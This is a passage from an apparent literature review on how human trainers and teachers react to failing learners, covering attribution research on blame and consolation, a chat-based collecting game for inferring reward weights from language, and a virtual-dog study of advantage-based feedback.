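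In the single-drop condition, Sidney makes the same poor move six times in a row, which is the closest this experiment comes to repeated failure. But six moves is a short run, and the steady-decline condition ended in much worse moves, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The experiment also doesn't show that trainers would have punished Sidney if they could. People who can both reward and punish a software agent tend to give more reward than punishment.

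### Anger at low effort, pity for low ability

Many teachers comfort pupils who do badly instead of scolding them. The choice seems to depend on the teacher's *attribution*, the cause they assign to the failure. *Teacher Response to Learning Disability* sets out the standard theory, developed by Bernard Weiner, Sandra Graham and others. Teachers who blame a failure on low effort feel angry and are inclined to punish, because pupils can control how hard they try. If they blame low ability, which pupils can't control, they feel pity, punish less and reward more. They also expect the pupil to fail again, because ability seems permanent.

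In an early experiment, Weiner and Kukla (1970) asked students to act as teachers and reward or punish pupils for their test results. The students punished pupils who hadn't tried, but punished them less if they also had low ability. Among pupils who had tried, the students rewarded those with low ability more than those with high ability.

*Teacher Response to Learning Disability* extended this to 97 working teachers in California. They read about eight boys who had just failed a test. The boys differed in ability, in how hard they usually worked and in whether they got special support for a learning disability. For example, Andrew had low ability, worked "slowly, but hard" and received the support. The teachers gave each boy a score from +5 (reward) to −5 (punishment), and rated their anger and pity and how likely he was to fail again.

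In most cases, teachers gave boys with a learning disability more reward and less punishment than boys with the same ability and effort but no disability, and felt more pity and less anger towards them. They also thought the boys with a disability were more likely to fail in future. A teacher can therefore give a learner a kinder score while expecting less of him in future, which is a problem for anyone who reads the score as a measure of performance. The scale also had no zero, so a teacher who only wanted to show a boy a better method had to record that as a reward or a punishment.

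Pupils can infer from these reactions what a teacher thinks of their ability. Weiner, Graham and colleagues found in 1982 that pupils took anger as a sign that the teacher thought they could do better, and pity as a sign that the teacher thought they couldn't. As a result, blame after a failure sometimes makes the person blamed seem more able, while praise after a success can make someone seem less able, as Kaspar and Stelz note in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*.

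This might look like an argument for anger, but a comparison with more constructive responses suggests otherwise. In the first part of *Teacher communications and student interpretations* (1994), 60 Israeli primary school teachers reported what they would say to a failing pupil. As the theory predicts, low effort drew anger and demands for better work, and low ability drew pity and offers of help. In the second part, 178 children in grades 3 and 6 read about a teacher who responded to a pupil in one of three ways:

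- telling the pupil, "I expect to hear better answers than that from you"
- turning to somebody else for help
- offering to show the pupil the mistake and work out the answer together

The older children took anger to mean that the pupil hadn't tried hard enough, largely in line with the theory, so they predicted more effort next time. The younger ones blamed low effort whatever the teacher said, and the angrier they thought the teacher was, the less effort they predicted. Both age groups were most optimistic about the pupil's future effort after the third response. These were predictions about an imaginary pupil, but they suggest that a teacher who suspects low ability can still respond without discouraging the child.

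Unsolicited help has its own risks. *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025) describes a study in which girls aged 6 to 11 felt less smart after an experimenter gave them unsolicited help with paper folding. According to NRCGT's *Avoid the Appearance of Unsolicited Help*, Graham and Barker (1990) found that classmates who see a pupil getting such help also conclude that the pupil is less capable. Wood and Wood's suggestion that a tutoring program should offer help to a pupil like Max before he asks carries these risks, but they may be worth taking for someone who has just made 13 errors in a row.

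### Consoling a student for low ability

Some teachers infer low ability from a bad result more readily than others. Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012), in *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math*, examined one possible reason, the belief that mathematical ability is fixed. They asked 41 undergraduates to imagine teaching a 12- or 13-year-old girl who had scored 65% on the first test of the year. Those who believed more strongly in fixed ability attributed 42% of her result to a lack of mathematical intelligence, compared with 31% among those who thought that ability can grow. Both groups attributed the rest to a lack of hard work.

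To test whether the belief was the cause, Rattan and colleagues gave another 95 undergraduates an article arguing either that mathematical intelligence is mostly genetic or that it mostly depends on people's willingness to develop it. Those who read that it is mostly genetic blamed low ability more (42% compared with 26%). They were also more willing to console the student, for example by saying that some people aren't "math people", and slightly more willing to take steps like setting less homework.

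Readers rated their likelihood of consoling at an average of 3.7 after the first article and 2.6 after the second, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 8 (extremely likely). The effect was clear, but both averages are on the unlikely side, so the typical reader of the first article still didn't intend to console anyone.

The pattern held among 41 doctoral students in mathematical fields, nearly all of whom had taught undergraduates. Those who believed more strongly that ability is fixed expected less improvement from a student who had failed one test. They were also more inclined to comfort him and to use approaches that might put him off the subject, such as talking with him about dropping the class.

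Rattan and colleagues then tested how students respond to such comfort by asking 54 of them to imagine getting 65% on a calculus test and meeting their professor. In every version, the professor said that they were talented in general and that he or she cared. One group heard nothing else. The comfort group also heard that not everyone is a "math person", and that the professor would call on them less in class and give them easier tasks. The strategy group also heard that they should change how they studied and consider a tutor, and that the professor would call on them more and give them harder tasks.

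Bonilla repeated this experiment with another 54 students after registering the plan (*Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck*, 2025).

| What the professor added to the caring words | Motivation (1–7), original | Motivation (1–7), replication | Expected final mark, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort for low ability | 3.3 | 3.0 | about 71% |
| Study strategies and harder work | 5.3 | 5.5 | about 81% |
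| Nothing | 4.5 | 5.3 | about 78% |

In both experiments, comfort left students less motivated than strategy advice or caring words alone, and it lowered the final mark they expected. Every group heard some kind words, so those don't explain the difference. This is good evidence that this kind of comfort discourages people. There is little evidence that the strategy advice encouraged students, because those who received it weren't reliably more motivated than those who heard only the caring words.

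It is hard to tell which part of the comforting message discouraged students, because it combined "Not everyone is a math person" with easier tasks and fewer questions, and either could have had that effect. The students were also only imagining the meeting, and nobody measured whether they later studied less or did worse.

Teachers can comfort a student without referring to ability. Fwu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of teacher feedback on students’ decisions*, studied teachers and students in Taiwan, where many people regard self-improvement as a duty. Teachers who held this belief strongly were more likely to attribute a poor mark to a student's failure to do that duty. They were also more likely to comfort the student by praising a good attitude and suggesting ways to study, and to urge the student to work harder. Students who received these messages planned to persist with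 mathematics, whereas comfort for low ability pushed them towards other subjects.

One result complicates the theory. Teachers who believed strongly that ability is fixed gave more comfort for low ability than other teachers did, but they were no more likely to say that the student lacked ability. Perhaps they didn't want to admit such a harsh judgement, or perhaps some teachers say "not everyone has a talent for this" out of habit, without judging the student.

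### What would decide the reaction

When a pupil scores only 30, the best predictor of whether the teacher will scold, go quiet or console is what the teacher thinks went wrong. The teacher is likely to scold if the cause seems to be carelessness and to console if it seems to be lack of talent. If the teacher thinks nobody has explained the topic properly, the theory gives no reason to expect anger or pity towards the pupil, and the teacher may simply explain it.

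Agnew's students could only reward or withhold reward, so they would have had to express both annoyance and pity with the same key. A student who was annoyed with Sidney would press it less, and one who felt sorry for it might press it more, as the Californian teachers did with their scores. People sometimes encourage a failing robot too. If a trainer can only give a number, we can't tell from the number alone whether a generous score reflects approval or sympathy.

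Repeated failure could lead a teacher to console a pupil or to stay angry. A pupil who works hard and keeps failing looks more and more like someone who lacks ability, which makes the teacher more likely to offer comfort and expect little. But teachers may also come to see laziness as permanent. *Teacher Response to Learning Disability* discusses a 1990 study by Tollefson and colleagues, which suggests that teachers see low achievers' effort as fairly stable. If so, their anger at a pupil they consider lazy could last as long as the failures do.

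The experiments on attribution and consolation described a single failed test or wrong answer, sometimes with a sentence or two about the pupil's habits, so they can't show whether repeated failure itself or its perceived cause matters more to trainers' feedback. A better test would use a scripted learner that makes the same mistake five times. Half the trainers would be told that the learner rushes its work, and the other half that it works slowly and carefully. After each mistake, they could scold, console, explain or say nothing. If repetition itself makes people give up on a learner, both groups should console more as the mistakes continue. If the perceived cause matters more, the first group should keep scolding while the second becomes kinder.

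Predicting the teacher's reaction doesn't tell us which reaction would help the pupil. Testing that would require randomly assigning pupils who scored 30 to receive a scolding, comfort, an explanation or no response. Teachers may combine these responses, however. About three-fifths of the teachers in the study by Fwu and colleagues were inclined to comfort a student for low ability, praise the student's attitude and urge harder work, all at once.

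## One person teaching another by chat in a collecting game

In the collecting game run by Sumers and colleagues, trainers watched real learners play ten levels in a row and could type anything they liked after each one. Most of the teachers in the experiments on blame and comfort, by contrast, were responding to an imaginary pupil who had failed once. The game shows how feedback varies with a learner's performance and includes one clear setback, but it provides much less evidence about learners who repeat the same failure.

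### How the game works

Each level has 20 objects, five in each corner of the screen. The learner has 8 seconds to steer a robot and collect objects, which is only enough time to reach one corner. Each object is worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner sees only its colour and shape. Colour determines whether the object adds or subtracts points, and shape determines how many. There are 36 versions of this code, and each pair keeps the same one throughout. In one version, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles only 1 to 3.

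After the 8 seconds, the trainer, who could see the points as well as the shapes, had unlimited time to type. Both players earned a bonus of up to $1 based on the learner's score, so the trainers had a reason to teach well.

Both players also saw the score after each level. Sumers and colleagues found that this kept people involved, but it let learners work out some of the code by themselves. In an earlier version of the game, described in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), 55 people played alone and saw only the shapes, the colours and their score. They averaged 59 points over ten levels, compared with 100 for learners who had a chat trainer and 168 for people who could see what every object was worth. The trainers clearly helped, but some of the improvement in the main experiment would probably have happened without them.

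### What the trainers typed

Across all levels, 63% of episodes (one attempt plus the messages about it) contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% corrective. The shares add up to more than 100% because some trainers used several kinds at once.

Sumers and colleagues think corrections were rare because the best route is hard to put into words. A learner who reaches a corner can collect any combination of its five objects, which makes 31 possibilities per corner and 124 per level. Naming the valuable colours and shapes is much easier. The corrections trainers gave all referred to a whole corner, as in "Top left would have been better."

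Trainers relied more on description at first, then moved towards evaluation as the learners' scores rose. This resembles contingent help, because the trainers gave less specific information to learners who were doing well.

What trainers can see also affects what they type. In *Show or Tell?*, some chat trainers saw how many points each object was worth but not its colour or shape. Words for colours and shapes made up 24% of the text from trainers with the full view and 2% from those without it. The second group wrote about positions and particular objects, such as "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1". Their learners averaged 59 points, the same as people with no trainer. Trainers who replayed the level as a demonstration did about equally well with either view (98 and 105 points).

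Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, found the same pattern with new pairs and simpler rules. When trainers could see the colours and shapes, chat's advantage over demonstration was larger for the more complex rules. So a trainer may fail to describe the task because they can't see the relevant features, even if the learner badly needs a description. Comments about particular objects also seem to be of little use once those objects are gone.

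### The setback on level 6

Learners scored poorly on level 6, and the trend reversed, with trainers moving back from evaluation towards description.

A drop in the score this late in the session helps separate the effect of performance from that of elapsed time. We would expect more description on level 6 than on level 5 if teachers were responding to the learner's performance, but not if they were getting bored or had already explained every colour.

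This argument requires all the pairs to have played the same levels in the same order. Sumers and colleagues don't quite say this about the main experiment, but they do say that the rewards available on each level were the same for everyone. For the 2023 experiments, which used the same kind of game, they say that everyone played the same ten levels in the same order. A random order would also have spread a difficult level across the session, making a sharp drop in the average score at the sixth level unlikely. So everyone very likely played the same level sixth.

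But if everyone played the same map sixth, something about that map could have caused the change in feedback. Perhaps its best corner mixed very good objects with very bad ones, which would give trainers something new to explain however well the learner did. A map whose best corner is worth little would also produce low scores, even from learners who chose well. The trainers could see all the points, so they might not have seen such a score as a failure.

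The average also doesn't show whether the trainers who went back to description were the ones whose learners did badly. A better test would compare pairs within level 6, where the map and the time are the same for everyone. If performance matters, trainers whose learners did badly should have increased their use of description from level 5 to level 6 more than trainers whose learners did well. The data are public, so this would be fairly easy to check. For now, the evidence for the reversal is a graph and its caption, without a statistical test, and the messages were labeled by a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

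I would not be surprised by a similar result elsewhere, but we cannot tell from one bad level what trainers do after a second or third.

Trainers might explain more each time the learner fails, or they might give up on explaining. In a few pairs, the learner didn't listen and the trainer became frustrated, which is closer to repeated failure, but Sumers and colleagues didn't analyse those pairs separately.

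### Turning a message into reward weights

Sumers and colleagues collected these messages so that a machine could learn what a trainer wants from ordinary language. Their method treats each message as a clue about hidden *reward weights*, the number of points that each kind of object is worth:

sentiment = **f** · **w** + noise

Here **w** is the list of reward weights, and **f** lists the proportions of each kind of object that the message refers to. The product **f** · **w** is therefore the average value of those objects. The noise accounts for people expressing themselves imprecisely.

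The sentiment score measures how positive the words are. Sumers and colleagues compute it with a standard program and scale it to run from −30 to 30. For example, "Keep it up excellent" gets +17 and "Not a good move" gets −10.

The kind of feedback determines which objects **f** covers. For "good job", it covers everything the learner has just collected. For "top left would have been better", it covers the objects in that corner, and for "pink squares are good", only pink squares. The entries in **f** add up to 1, so if a message covers five objects, each of a different kind, each kind gets a weight of one fifth.

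Suppose there are only two kinds of object, pink squares worth 9 points and blue triangles worth −2. The learner doesn't know this and collects one of each, scoring 7. The trainer could type "good job" or "pink squares are good". To keep the comparison fair, suppose both messages have a sentiment of 10.

"Good job" refers equally to both objects, so it gives the learner this equation:

10 = ½*w*(pink square) + ½*w*(blue triangle) + noise

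Values of 10 and 10 would fit, but so would 20 and 0, or 5 and 15. "Pink squares are good" gives a simpler equation:

10 = *w*(pink square) + noise

The learner first assumes that each weight is probably between −10 and 10, then uses Bayes' rule to combine that assumption with the message. With Sumers and colleagues' settings, its estimates would be as follows, where the number after ± is one standard deviation.

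| | Pink square | Blue triangle |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 9 | −2 |
| Estimate before any message | 0 ± 5 | 0 ± 5 |
| Estimate after "good job" | 9.6 ± 3.6 | 9.6 ± 3.6 |
| Estimate after "pink squares are good" | 9.8 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 5 |

After "good job", the learner values blue triangles as much as pink squares. If the next level has one corner full of blue triangles and another full of pink squares, it can only guess which to visit. After the description, it would go to the pink squares, although it has still learned nothing about blue triangles.

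Evaluative feedback can show which of the two kinds of object is good if the learner varies what it collects. If it next collects only blue triangles and the trainer types "not a good move", it can work out that the pink square deserved the earlier praise. But if it keeps collecting the same mixture, ten rounds of "bad" would make it surer that the mixture is bad on average without showing which object makes it bad. A single description could identify that object, so a trainer has good reason to switch from evaluating to explaining when a learner is stuck.

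### How well machines learned from the messages

Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners. The *literal* model uses the equation unchanged. The *pragmatic* model adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a neutral message such as "pink circles" as praise for pink circles, and it lowers its estimates for features the message leaves out, because trainers usually mention what matters. In the example above, "pink squares are good" would therefore also lower its estimate for blue triangles.

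The third learner is an *inference network*, a small neural network that predicts the reward weights directly from the trainer's words and a count of the objects collected. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 episodes from the first experiment, and created more examples from these by swapping colours and shapes in both the messages and the objects.

They then recruited 148 new people to train one of the three models live. They also replayed messages from the first experiment to each model, so the trainers couldn't adapt to it. Scores are the average percentage of the highest possible score on each level.

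| Learner | Replayed messages | Live trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic model | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Inference network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human learners | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic model did almost as well as the human learners, even though the humans could see their scores and the model could not. The comparison is rough because the human pairs and the live trainers were recruited on different platforms. Sumers and colleagues report that the two models built on the equation did significantly better than the network, but they combined live and replayed messages to get that result. With live trainers, the literal model and the network did about equally well, so the pragmatic model's advantage there came from its pragmatic assumptions.

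All three models did better with live trainers than with replayed messages, and the network improved most. It had done very badly on replayed messages from trainers with unusual ways of writing, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that live trainers adjusted their language to suit it. This is plausible, and if it is right, a learner's failures change a trainer's wording as well as the kind of feedback. But the two groups of trainers were recruited on different platforms, so the live trainers may just have been clearer writers.

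In a further test, each model received only one kind of feedback, drawn at random from all the trainers in the first experiment, and was scored on 100 new levels.

| Learner | Descriptive | Evaluative | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 40.6 | 38.7 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic model | 58.2 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Inference network | 53.2 | 54.3 | – |

Description worked best for the pragmatic model, as the two-object example suggests. It was barely better than evaluation for the literal model and slightly worse for the network. The advantage of description therefore depends heavily on how the learner interprets what a trainer leaves unsaid. The network also misinterpreted negative descriptions because it averaged the words in a message, ignoring their order.

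Evaluative feedback probably did unusually well in this test because much of the praise came from later levels, when learners were choosing good objects. The model received "good job" along with a record of a good attempt, which is almost as informative as a demonstration. The score of 50.4 is therefore weak evidence of how much a failing learner could gain from being told that its attempts are bad.

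Corrections did worst, but they were rare, and a correction such as "top left" refers to a corner that may contain both good and bad objects. Corrections could be much more useful in a task where each one identifies a single clear action.

Later programs have handled less restricted language. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a game where one person tells an assistant which flights to book. A model that inferred the preferences behind the requests was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as descriptions of actions. In the collecting game, the literal and pragmatic models relied on hand-written word lists to recognise colours and corners. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) instead uses large language models to turn written feedback into labels for the individual situations a learner passes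 through.

### When instructions beat descriptions

The collecting game shows that trainers often describe the value of features, but it doesn't show when they would do better to tell the learner what to do. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, using simulations of a guide helping someone pick mushrooms. An *instruction* names a mushroom to take, such as "take the spotted red one". It is like corrective feedback but comes before the attempt. A *description* gives the value of a feature, such as "spotted mushrooms are good".

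The best choice depends on how many patches of mushrooms the learner will visit after hearing the message. Sumers and colleagues call this number the *horizon*, *H*. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones, so the average value of a message is

*U* = (1/*H*) × *present* + (1 − 1/*H*) × *future*

where *present* is the reward the learner can expect in the first patch, and *future* is the average reward it can expect in each later one.

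Suppose the instruction "take the spotted red one" would earn 2 points in the first patch but an average of only 0.3 in each later patch, where that mushroom is often missing and the learner has to pick at random. The description "spotted mushrooms are good" would earn 1.5 points in the first patch and 1 point in each later one. If there is only one patch, the instruction earns more. With two patches, the description is slightly better, averaging 1.25 points per patch compared with 1.15. With four, the difference grows to about 1.1 compared with 0.7.

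Instructions also become more useful as the number of options grows. A teacher can always use an instruction to pick out the best mushroom in the patch, but several mushrooms may share the feature mentioned in a description.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose in this way. Each of 99 people acted as a guide for 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 messages. The guides could see one patch of three mushrooms and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches. For each tourist, they chose an instruction or a description from menus.

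As the theory predicts, guides preferred instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit, and descriptions when there were more. Almost all of them used both. Contrary to the theory, they nearly always described the mushrooms truthfully. A guide who cared only about the tourist's score would sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1.

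An instruction can hurt a learner who follows it for too long. In 57% of cases, the mushroom that the guide named was not the best kind overall, usually because nothing better was growing in that patch. A learner that always obeyed the instruction would keep taking that mushroom even after discovering a better one. Sumers and colleagues therefore built a learner that infers both the guide's horizon and the reward weights. It infers from an instruction that the guide was probably thinking about the current patch, so it is more cautious about applying the instruction elsewhere. Compared with a literal reading, this raised the expected reward in future patches by 0.42 points for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions.

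None of the guides saw what the tourists picked, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to failure. It does suggest that trainers' expectations about the next attempt affect how they teach. After seeing the same mistakes, a trainer who plans to supervise the learner closely might give instructions, while one who must soon leave the learner alone might explain the task.

The horizon may also help explain why corrections were so rare in the collecting game. By the time the trainer typed anything, the level was over, so a correction could no longer improve that attempt, and the next level had different objects in different places. By contrast, the charging robot from the first section faces the same two rooms every evening, so "go to the living room" is as useful on the tenth night as on the first. People training a learner that keeps failing at an unchanged task may therefore give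 far more corrections than the trainers in this game did.

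## Training a virtual dog with a good or bad history

In the collecting game, every level was different, and the learner's success depended partly on its trainer. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues used a scripted virtual dog that took the same short walk three times. This let them compare how people judge the same step by a learner that has improved, one that has got worse and one that hasn't changed.

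The dog had to cross a small grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green squares. The trainers, recruited online, were told that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Before starting, they watched examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green squares.

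After every step, the trainer set a slider whose labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. MacGlashan and colleagues recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0.

On the first two walks, one group of trainers saw a bad dog, another saw an alright dog, and the third saw a good dog. On the third walk, every dog took the alright route. The crucial measurement is the feedback on the first step of that walk, when the dog moved left. Every group saw this step at the same point in the session, so tiredness is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

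| Group | First two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The last column reports Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether a group's responses tend to fall on one side of zero. A one-sided test checks only the direction the researchers predicted. The improving group was also significantly more positive than each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). The steady and degrading groups didn't differ reliably, so the gap between −18.3 and −10.8 may be due to chance.

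*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used a slider with similar labels, spaced equally, and 79% of responses were on or very near a label. If MacGlashan and colleagues spaced their labels the same way, the typical trainer praised the improving dog and scolded the steady one.

The evidence for praise is weaker than the evidence for scolding. A two-sided test on the improving group would have given a p of about 0.09, which researchers don't usually count as significant. Not everyone in that group gave praise, either. At least half gave 24 or more, but the mean was only 9.8, so the rest must have averaged about −4 or lower. MacGlashan and colleagues also don't report how many people took part, so it's hard to judge how precise the averages are. But the difference between the groups is good evidence that a learner's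 history can change the feedback on a single step from blame to praise.

### Comparing a step with the learner's habits

The dog experiment is evidence against models in which feedback depends only on the action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, calls such models *policy-independent*. One example is the model behind TAMER, an earlier method for learning from human scores.

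The advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues propose as a better model, has a precise definition:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

- *s* is the learner's situation, such as standing on the first square.
- *a* is the action it takes there, such as moving left.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* now and then follows its usual policy, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.
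- *V*(*s*) is the total it can expect if it follows its usual policy from the start. This is the average of the *Q* values in that situation, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action.
- *A*(*s*, *a*) is the advantage, the difference between the two.

Suppose the dog has three possible first steps, worth 0, 5 and 10, and has already mastered the rest of the walk, so these values stay the same whichever first step it usually takes. A dog that always takes the worst step has a *V* of 0, so the middle step has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5. A dog that always takes the best step has a *V* of 10, so the same middle step has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5.

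| The dog's usual first step | *V* | Advantage of the worst step | Advantage of the middle step | Advantage of the best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always the middle one | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The "middle step" column corresponds to the three groups in the experiment. It correctly predicts praise for the improving dog and blame for the degrading one. (Only the signs and the order matter here, because the values 0, 5 and 10 are invented and have no fixed relation to the slider.)

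The formula also matches some advice for professional animal trainers. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer following it would praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, and punish the same action once the learner can do better. The trainer would also respond more strongly to larger changes in behaviour. Both are standard techniques for changing behaviour, and the first gives the learner a direction to follow before it can manage the whole task. This is a reason to want such feedback, but weak evidence that untrained people give it.

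### Why praise fades

Suppose the dog chooses only between the worst step, worth 0, and the best, worth 10. If it picks the best step with probability *p*, then *V* is 10*p*. The advantage is 10 − 10*p* for the best step and −10*p* for the worst.

| How often the dog picks the best step | Advantage of the best step | Advantage of the worst step |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +10 | 0 |
| 20% | +8 | −2 |
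| 50% | +5 | −5 |
| 80% | +2 | −8 |
| Always | 0 | −10 |

The best step is always worth 10, but as the dog improves, *V* rises and the step is less of an improvement on its usual behaviour. Once the step is a habit, *V* is also 10, so the step is no longer an improvement and gets no praise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with an ordinary reward function, which would keep rewarding the correct step at the same rate.

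Real trainers praise correct steps less over time, but they don't seem to stop. Ho and colleagues asked 41 people to train a scripted dog over a series of "game days", each lasting a few steps. The dog improved over the first four days and then took the correct route perfectly for seven. On a scale from −1 (a shock) to 1 (treats), feedback on the correct steps before the final one started at about 0.9 and fell by about 0.05 a day. On the twelfth day it was still about 0.4, close to the 0.5 that represented "Good dog".

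Boredom might explain some of the decline, but not why people kept praising a dog that had been perfect for a week. They probably knew how good it was, because their ratings of its ability had closely followed its true ability while it was learning (an average correlation of 0.93). The advantage formula therefore correctly predicts that praise declines but wrongly predicts that it stops, unless it would have stopped over a longer run.

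### A dog that always takes the slow route

Under the formula, negative feedback also weakens as the dog fails more often. In the last table, a bad step has an advantage of −8 for a dog that usually gets it right, −2 for one that gets it wrong four times in five, and 0 for one that always gets it wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues note that all feedback based on the advantage is "zero or negative" once a learner's policy is the best possible. By the same arithmetic, it is all zero or positive if the learner always makes the worst choice.

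The average advantage of a learner's own choices is always zero. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this result in a proof about learning from such feedback. For example, if a dog picks the best step 20% of the time, with an advantage of 8, and a worse step the other 80%, with an advantage of −2, its average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0. If trainers followed the formula exactly, a hopeless learner and a perfect one would both average zero over a long session.

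Some evidence suggests that people go easier on learners that usually fail. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people left more of a robot arm's impending failures uncorrected when it usually failed than when it usually succeeded. This fits the advantage formula, which subtracts the learner's average score from the score for the outcome. If a success scores 10 and a failure 0, the advantage of a failure is −2.5 for an arm that succeeds a quarter of the time and −7.5 for one that succeeds three-quarters of the time. The evidence is indirect, though, because people in the experiment pushed the arm, while the formula is about scores.

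The steady dog tests the formula more directly. It took the same slow route on all three walks, so the left step was what it usually did, and the advantage of that step was zero. Trainers who followed the formula would have left the slider at "do nothing", but the average was −18.3, and at least half of them gave −23.5 or lower. Changing the value of the middle step wouldn't make the formula fit, because *Q* and *V* would change by the same amount and the advantage would still be zero.

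MacGlashan and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, which appears only when their formula is compared with their averages. They predicted that the improving dog would get more praise than the other two, and it did. They also used a two-sided test for the steady group, which suggests they had no firm prediction about whether its feedback would be positive or negative.

The steady dog is a mild case of repeated failure, since it walked only three times and reached the goal each time without touching green. But if people scold a dog for repeating a passable walk, they seem unlikely to stay silent about one that keeps walking through the green squares.

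Simpler rules don't fit all three groups either. Ho and colleagues tested 39 people on 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog, so people had no history to consider. About 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded steps onto permitted squares, even in the wrong direction. The table shows what each rule would predict for the left step in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment.

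| Rule | Improving dog | Steady dog | Degrading dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advantage | Praise | Nothing | Blame |
| Reward correct steps and punish all others | Blame | Blame | Blame |
| Reward any step onto a permitted square | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| *Average feedback in the experiment* | *Praise* | *Blame* | *Blame* |

The averages could come from a mix of trainers, some of whom judged the dog against its past performance while others punished anything but the shortest route. Both kinds would punish the degrading dog, but only the second would punish the steady one. They would disagree about the improving dog, which might be why its mean was so far below its median. A single trainer could also combine the two rules. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on some of these experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) suggested adding trainers' beliefs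 about what the learner has learned so far to a model based on correctness.

Later papers usually describe the result as trainers rewarding improvement. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trainers tend to reward improvement on the learner's current competence "rather than absolute performance". That fits the improving dog well, but the steady dog's trainers seem to have cared about absolute performance too. Arumugam and colleagues say in one place that trainers judge an action in the context of the learner's current behaviour, and in another that trainers compare the learner's recent behaviour with the behaviour they want. If a learner keeps making the same poor choice, the first description predicts no feedback, while the second predicts negative feedback.

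Silence would also have been hard for the dog to interpret. Peng, Loftin and colleagues note in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* that a trainer who neither rewards nor punishes might mean "try something else" or "keep going". The formula assigns zero both to a perfect dog, which should keep going, and to a completely stuck one, which should try something else.

### Why trainers might have scolded the steady dog

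The trainers may have misjudged the steady dog's habits. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers can't see a learner's policy and have to estimate it from the learner's actions. After two walks, a trainer might have thought that the steady dog sometimes took the best first step. If the trainer put the chance of this at *q*, and the chance of the middle step at 1 − *q*, then *V* would be 5 + 5*q* and the middle step would have an advantage of −5*q*.

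This could explain mild disapproval. But on average, the steady dog got at least as much blame as the dog that had just taken the best route twice. The formula predicts equal blame only if *q* is close to 1, even though the trainers had heard that the steady dog was only "alright" and had never seen it take the shortest route.

It is more plausible that they expected progress. They had already given feedback on the left step twice, and may have thought that the dog should know better by now. People readily believe that a scripted dog is listening to them. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, none of the 37 trainers chose the lowest rating for how responsive the dog was, and the average was 3.45 out of 5. (That dog did improve, however, which would have made the illusion more convincing.)

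The examples of good behaviour could have had the same effect. Every trainer had seen a dog take the shortest route, so they knew that the steady dog was doing worse than that.

Either explanation would raise the standard above the dog's usual behaviour. Suppose trainers set it 30% of the way from the dog's usual result to the best one. If the possible results are worth 0, 5 and 10, the standard would be 3 for the improving dog, 6.5 for the steady dog and 10 for the degrading dog. The middle step would then get +2, −1.5 and −5. All three signs match the experiment, though the 30% is arbitrary. The degrading dog should also have got the most blame, and it didn't, but the difference between the steady and degrading groups wasn't reliable, so this isn't strong evidence against the idea.

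*Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that an example can shift people's standards. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments, in which each person watched two videos of software playing Atari games and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The first video showed a weak, middling or strong player, and the second always showed a middling one. In all three games tested, people rated the middling player higher after a weak one and lower after a strong one than the comparison group did.

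People who saw a middling player first gave it mean ratings of 2.6, 3.0 and 4.1 in the three games, where 3 meant "average". So people don't always strongly disapprove of middling performance when they have nothing better to compare it with. The comparison with the dog is loose, though, because rating a game isn't the same as training an animal, and the slider used with the dog had no label for "average".

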